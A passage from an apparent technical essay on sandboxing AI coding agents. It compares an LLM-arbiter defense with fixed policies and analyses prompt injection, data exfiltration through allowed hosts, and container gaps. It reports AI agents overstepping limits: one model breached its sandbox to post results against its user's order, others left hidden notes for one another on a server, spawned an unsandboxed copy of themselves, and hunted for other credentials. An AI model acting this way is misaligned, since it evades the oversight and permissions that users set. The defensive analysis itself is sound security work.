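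AgentBouncer wrongly denied at least one access in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but most of those calls still worked. In the runs with attacks, 79% of the calls with wrong denials involved `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists the computer's user accounts. Commands such as `ls` read it to show file owners' names. If they can't read it, they show numbers instead, which disrupts the user's work much less than a blocked command would.

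#### Delay and cost

AgentBouncer increased the average task's time from 60 to 108 seconds (79%) and added 0.36 cents (38%) to its cost of just under one US cent. AgentSentinel increased the time by 356% and the cost by 364%.

The delay would be much longer if the arbiter decided every access. An average task produced 28,167 decisions, and the arbiter made only 7.8 of them. Nearly 97% came from the fixed list, and almost all the rest were reused from saved decisions. Joos and Pradel estimate that sending every decision to the arbiter would take 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task.

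A developer watching the agent would probably notice the extra 48 seconds, but they matter less in a long background session, where getting an answer to a single prompt can take much longer.

#### Attacks that got through

Thirty-six of the 340 attacks succeeded. Most involved an action that isn't clearly harmful, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. The 10.59% figure therefore overstates how often the agent did serious damage in these tests.

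The failures with `~/.bashrc` are more worrying. The arbiter sees that a command would write to the file but not what it would write, so it can't tell a useful setting from malicious code. Five of 20 such attacks succeeded. Code that causes damage later, such as when another system runs the project's tests, could get through for a similar reason.

Extended approvals caused problems too. In one run, the arbiter allowed a harmless read of a system setting and extended the approval to all of `/sys`, a directory of kernel and hardware information. A malicious tool later read a different setting there without a new decision. Saved decisions accounted for two of the 36 successful attacks.

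#### No comparison with an ordinary sandbox

None of the other defenses was a sandbox like the ones in Codex or Claude Code, but Joos and Pradel also ran AgentBouncer with the arbiter turned off, so the system denied everything outside its fixed list. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.24% of tasks. They take this as evidence that a fixed policy can't suit open-ended work.

That conclusion is too strong, because the fixed list didn't let the agent write to the project, and nobody would give a coding agent a policy like that. A better test would use something like Codex's `workspace-write` mode, which allows edits in the project and blocks the network. That mode would have stopped the attacks that send data out or overwrite system files, though not those that only read a sensitive file. The agent would probably still have completed most of the tasks if the software they needed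 was already installed. The results show that AgentBouncer is much safer than no supervision, but not how much the arbiter adds to a normal sandbox.

All of these results come from the researchers who built AgentBouncer. They haven't yet released the code or the attacks, so nobody else can repeat the tests. They tested one agent, `mini-swe-agent`. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as both agent and arbiter, 7.65% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 87.06% of tasks, so the approach doesn't depend on a single model. Joos and Pradel don't report any product that uses AgentBouncer.

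### Trusting a policy or a model

Both systems depend on the Linux kernel and on their own supervising program. Sandlock also depends on whoever writes the policy. If the policy for the test stage allows a host by mistake, every run will allow it, but a person can find the mistake by reading the policy. AgentBouncer also depends on the arbiter's decision being correct each time, and a language model's output for the same question can differ between runs.

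An attacker can also try to influence the arbiter. AgentBouncer doesn't show the arbiter tool output, where hostile text often appears, but it shows it the task description. Attacks that put instructions there succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for the other attacks. Landlock doesn't read the task description, so no wording in it can change a rule that Landlock enforces.

AgentBouncer may also be more vulnerable to attacks that change an argument after the check. Sandlock avoids this for files by using Landlock, but AgentBouncer checks file paths in a separate program before the kernel acts. Joos and Pradel don't explain how it ensures that the kernel uses the path the arbiter approved.

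Smaller permission decisions don't always separate programs better, either. In the earlier npm example, npm has to read a settings file that contains an access token, but the packages' install scripts shouldn't read it. AgentBouncer saves its decision under the operation and the file, without recording which program asked. Once it has let npm open the file, it also lets a script open it in the same way during the same task. Through the proxy, the arbiter could still stop the script from sending the token out. Sandlock could enforce the two-command split described earlier, in which the scripts can't read the file at all.

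AgentBouncer is more useful when nobody can plan the stages in advance. An agent that finds an unfamiliar build tool halfway through a task may need a directory that no policy mentions. Sandlock would block access until someone changed the policy, while AgentBouncer could allow access to that directory without lifting any other limit.

A harness could use both methods, with fixed rules for files that no task should touch and a model for requests the rules don't cover. Joos and Pradel recommend combining AgentBouncer with least-privilege controls. AgentBouncer's fixed list can also contain rules that deny access before a request reaches the arbiter, but Joos and Pradel left such rules out of their tests to avoid tailoring the system to known attacks.

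## What an approval that lifts several limits puts at risk

Access that a command doesn't need is harmless while the command works as intended, but it can do harm when the agent makes a mistake or someone manipulates the agent. The table compares what could then go wrong under each of four grants. It assumes that the command runs under the developer's own account, the sandbox leaves most of the disk readable, and the developer has written rules to hide a few password files.

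| | Workspace only | Workspace and one host | Workspace and any host | No sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of secrets | can read many but not send them out | can send them to that host | can send them anywhere | can also send the ones the sandbox hid |
| Damage outside the project | temporary files only | data on that host that the developer's login can change | data on any online service the developer can log in to | also every local file the developer can change |
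| Lasting changes | build scripts and tests in the project | the same | the same | also shell startup files, Git hooks and installed programs |
| Agent's own settings | protected | protected | protected | open to change |
| Local services | mostly blocked | mostly blocked | depends on what "any host" covers | open |

Even a command limited to the workspace can delete a week's work or change a test so that it always passes. OpenAI recommends committing often, which makes such changes easier to find and undo, but Git can't restore uncommitted work.

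Hiding password files doesn't hide credentials stored in environment variables. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, sandboxed commands in Claude Code inherited these variables from the program that started them. A separate setting removes the credentials for Anthropic and cloud providers.

### Damage that file limits don't prevent

A command can do serious damage outside the project without changing any local files outside it. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its models did things users hadn't intended. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a remote Git server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. In a third, an agent tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database.

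All three actions normally require a network connection, and none requires write access outside the workspace. Limiting network access to a package registry would have blocked them. But approving access to the Git server would have allowed the branch deletion, as an escalation would, so limiting a command to one host helps only if the developer's login can't do much harm there.

Removing the sandbox adds local damage to this. A cleanup script with a wrong path could then delete the developer's photos or another project.

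### Changes that last after the command ends

A command that runs once without a sandbox can alter a file that takes effect later, such as a shell startup file. Anthropic also warns about writes to system configuration and to the directories that hold programs the developer runs by name. These changes are easy to miss because Git shows changes to a project's files, but many developers have nothing similar for the rest of their home directory.

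The agent's own settings are a special case because they determine what later sessions can do. As of November 2026, Anthropic warned that a session that can write to certain Claude Code configuration files could leave behind hooks, permission rules or MCP servers that run without a sandbox at the next launch. In the worst case, approving one download outside the sandbox also loosens the limits on every later session.

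Many developers run a test database or web server that accepts any connection from the same computer without a password. Codex's filtering proxy blocks access to these services by default, even when a rule allows every host. If the network is on without the proxy, a command can probably reach them.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

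- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate outward that could carry the data to the attacker

The combination is dangerous because a language model can't reliably tell apart its user's instructions and instructions in the text it reads. Pirch and colleagues found that all four general-purpose agents in their study put trusted and untrusted text into the same context. Coding agents do much the same when they read a web page or a file in a downloaded project.

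The next table shows what each grant contributes to the trifecta.

| Grant | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace only | the project and most of the disk | files in the project | none for shell commands |
| One host | the same | also whatever that host serves | that host |
| Any host | the same | also any public page | any host |
| No sandbox | also the files that the sandbox hid | the same as with any host | any host, and local services |

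A coding agent often has two of the trifecta's three elements before anyone approves anything. Any network access, even to a single approved host, can supply the third. Approving only one host does leave an attacker far fewer places to receive the data, though. Removing the sandbox lets the command reach any destination and also exposes the files that the developer had chosen to hide.

Choosing full access for a Codex session can also expose the agent to more untrusted content. According to OpenAI's June 2026 documentation, web search normally uses an index that the company maintains, but full-access settings switch it to live pages by default. OpenAI advises treating results from either source as untrusted.

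A shell sandbox restricts only commands, but the trifecta can arise from anything the agent can use. In *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes a 2025 demonstration by PromptArmor against Google's Antigravity code editor. Hidden text on a web page led the agent to collect credentials and code from the workspace and send them out through a separate browser agent. Blocking network access for shell commands would not have stopped the browser agent from sending the data.

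Willison wrote in 2025 that there was "a very good chance" a model would obey such instructions. That is now too pessimistic for some models, as the low attack rates in Anthropic's commissioned tests suggest. But he also argues that a filter that catches 95% of attacks is still inadequate, because attackers can keep changing the wording. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

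1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the 5.83% rate measured for Codex with Auto-review, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. At the 0.09% rate for the Claude models without a classifier, the chance would be about 2%. These figures only illustrate how quickly a small risk can grow, because real attempts aren't independent and the test scenarios may not resemble a developer's work.

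### Why an allowed host can still receive data

Many sites that serve files also accept them, which is presumably why OpenAI's internal Codex policy blocks `pastebin.com`, where anyone can post text. The hosted version of Codex offered a list of 71 common package sites in June 2025, and Willison warned in *Codex agent internet access* that any of them might offer a way to send data out.

OpenAI also let users of the hosted version restrict requests to methods that normally only retrieve information. This blocks ordinary uploads but not every leak, because the address of a requested page can contain data.

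A server can also receive messages that its owner never expected. OpenAI gave agents in its research environment access to an internal package server so that they wouldn't need to contact public registries. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, agents began using the server in May to leave notes for one another. They didn't need to exploit a software flaw, because they had shared credentials that let them write files there. The notes went to other agents, but a thief with access to the same server could have read them.

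The check on the host's name can also fail. Claude Code's built-in proxy, as Anthropic described it in June 2026, relied on the name the program supplied and didn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warned that code in the sandbox might therefore be able to reach hosts outside the allowed list. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check more, but it has the drawbacks described earlier.

### Errors, prompt injection and overreach

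The same grant carries different risks depending on why the agent does something harmful.

An honest error happens when the agent misunderstands the situation. It might mistake a shared database for a test copy, or think a branch is its own when someone else is using it. The damage depends on what the mistaken action happens to affect, so limiting the files and services a command can change is a good protection.

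An attacker who uses prompt injection chooses the target, so stealing data takes only one valuable secret and one host that can receive it. Blocking writes outside the project does little to prevent this theft. Hiding the secret or blocking network access is more useful.

In the third case, which Anthropic calls overeager behavior, the agent goes beyond what the user authorized while trying to complete the user's task. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, an agent that couldn't log in to a service began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. An all-or-nothing approval is particularly risky here, because an agent looking for another way to finish a task may use access that the task wasn't supposed to require.

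OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more persistent model in an internal evaluation. The user had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a pull request on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that step.

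This case is hard to classify because the model followed the GitHub instructions in its task materials over a direct order from its user, but nobody had planted those instructions to deceive it. A sandbox has to account for this kind of persistence even when there is no attacker.

Anthropic's March 2026 list of causes also included a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own, but the company said it did not currently see this in practice. In a later assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, however, Anthropic acknowledged that testing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The behavior may be closer to overreach than to an independent goal, since part of Anthropic's response is to remove training tasks that reward unwanted shortcuts.

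A malicious package can also cause harm when the agent does everything right. In the Rust example, the agent could install exactly the library the user asked for, and the library's build script could still steal a key. None of the three explanations about the agent would apply, but the amount of access would matter just as much.

### The missing incident

There seems to be no official 2026 incident report from OpenAI, Anthropic or the UK AI Security Institute in which an approval for one kind of access caused harm by lifting unrelated limits. The incidents they have reported began differently:

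| Incident | How the agents got the access |
|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, July | through software vulnerabilities |
| Claude models enter three real computer systems, reported 30 July | through a misconfigured test environment |
| Claude Mythos 5 acts without authorization in the Institute's tests, reported 4 August | the testers had deliberately given it internet access |

The Claude cases come from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). They show that agents can misuse internet access, but they aren't evidence about approvals.

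The closest match is in OpenAI's long-horizon report. A model needed a command-line tool for Linear, an issue tracker, and started a second, unsandboxed copy of Codex with the `--yolo` option. OpenAI says the model could have used the tool without that option, so the second copy had more access than it needed, as can happen with an all-or-nothing approval. But OpenAI doesn't describe anyone approving the session or any harm from it, and it classed the behavior as low severity.

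The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that wide approvals are safe. The Hugging Face incident happened during security evaluations, and the models ran without the Auto-review system that OpenAI's products use. Such tests are unlikely to show what happens when a tired developer approves a build. A developer who loses a folder this way may never learn which approval was responsible, and has little reason to expect an official report. The size of the risk is therefore unknown, even though the extra access is well documented.

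### Arguments for wide approvals

The fact that the user saw a command and agreed to it is a good defense of a wide approval when the command is short and its text describes its effects, but not for a command like `cargo build`. OpenAI acknowledges that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, and attributes this to lack of expertise, fatigue or both.

A user can also agree to an action without agreeing to everything it affects. Anthropic's classifier often missed this distinction in the errors described earlier. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly authorize overwriting a branch's history. People can presumably make the same mistake when they approve a download without realizing they are also approving access to every file.

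Often no user sees the command at all, because Claude Code's auto mode or Codex's Auto-review answers the request instead.

A better argument is that developers already run these commands without a sandbox. Running `cargo build` in an ordinary terminal gives the project's dependencies the same access that an approved escalation would. If the developer builds the project this way every day, one more build by an agent adds little risk.

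The argument is much weaker when the agent has changed what the command will run. It may have edited the build script minutes earlier or added a package recommended on a web page that the developer never read. By default, Anthropic's classifier allows the agent to install packages that the project already lists but blocks code copied from outside repositories. This distinction is useful because the developer has at least had a chance to consider the listed packages.

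Agents also run many more commands than most people type, and some keep trying after a failure. A small risk that a developer accepts a few times a day may not be acceptable when repeated hundreds of times in an unattended session.

### What a container or virtual machine leaves exposed

A developer can also limit the damage by running the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine. If the container has its own files and network access, (R_C, W_C, H_C), an approval that removes the inner sandbox gives the command access to those sets instead of everything on the computer. This is the best argument for wide approvals, because a mistake can't delete files that aren't in the container.

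The protection depends on what the developer puts inside. Several things often remain exposed:

- The project is usually a shared folder that the agent can change, and a command can damage it just as it could outside the container.
- The container may hold access tokens, including the agent's own login. For this reason, OpenAI recommends running Codex with full access in a development container only for trusted projects.
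- If the container has open network access, a command can send out anything it can read, including private source code.
- If the developer shares the agent's configuration folder with the container, changes to it can affect later sessions outside.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish example containers with a firewall that allows only listed hosts. The developer still has to decide which hosts the work needs, but does so once, before the agent starts, and a hasty approval during the session can't easily undo that decision.

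A virtual machine isolates the agent more strongly than a container does, because it has its own kernel while a container normally shares the host's. But a token inside a virtual machine is no safer from the agent than one inside a container. Anthropic's cloud sessions reduce that risk by keeping the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and giving the agent a credential with narrower access. The agent could still misuse that credential, but it couldn't reach everything the user's token gives access to.

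Code can also leave the container through the developer's ordinary work. If a command has planted harmful code in the project's tests, the container limits that code only until the developer runs the tests in an ordinary terminal. Anthropic recommends reviewing the writable folders after an unattended run with its sandbox runtime, and the same check makes sense for a project folder shared with a container.
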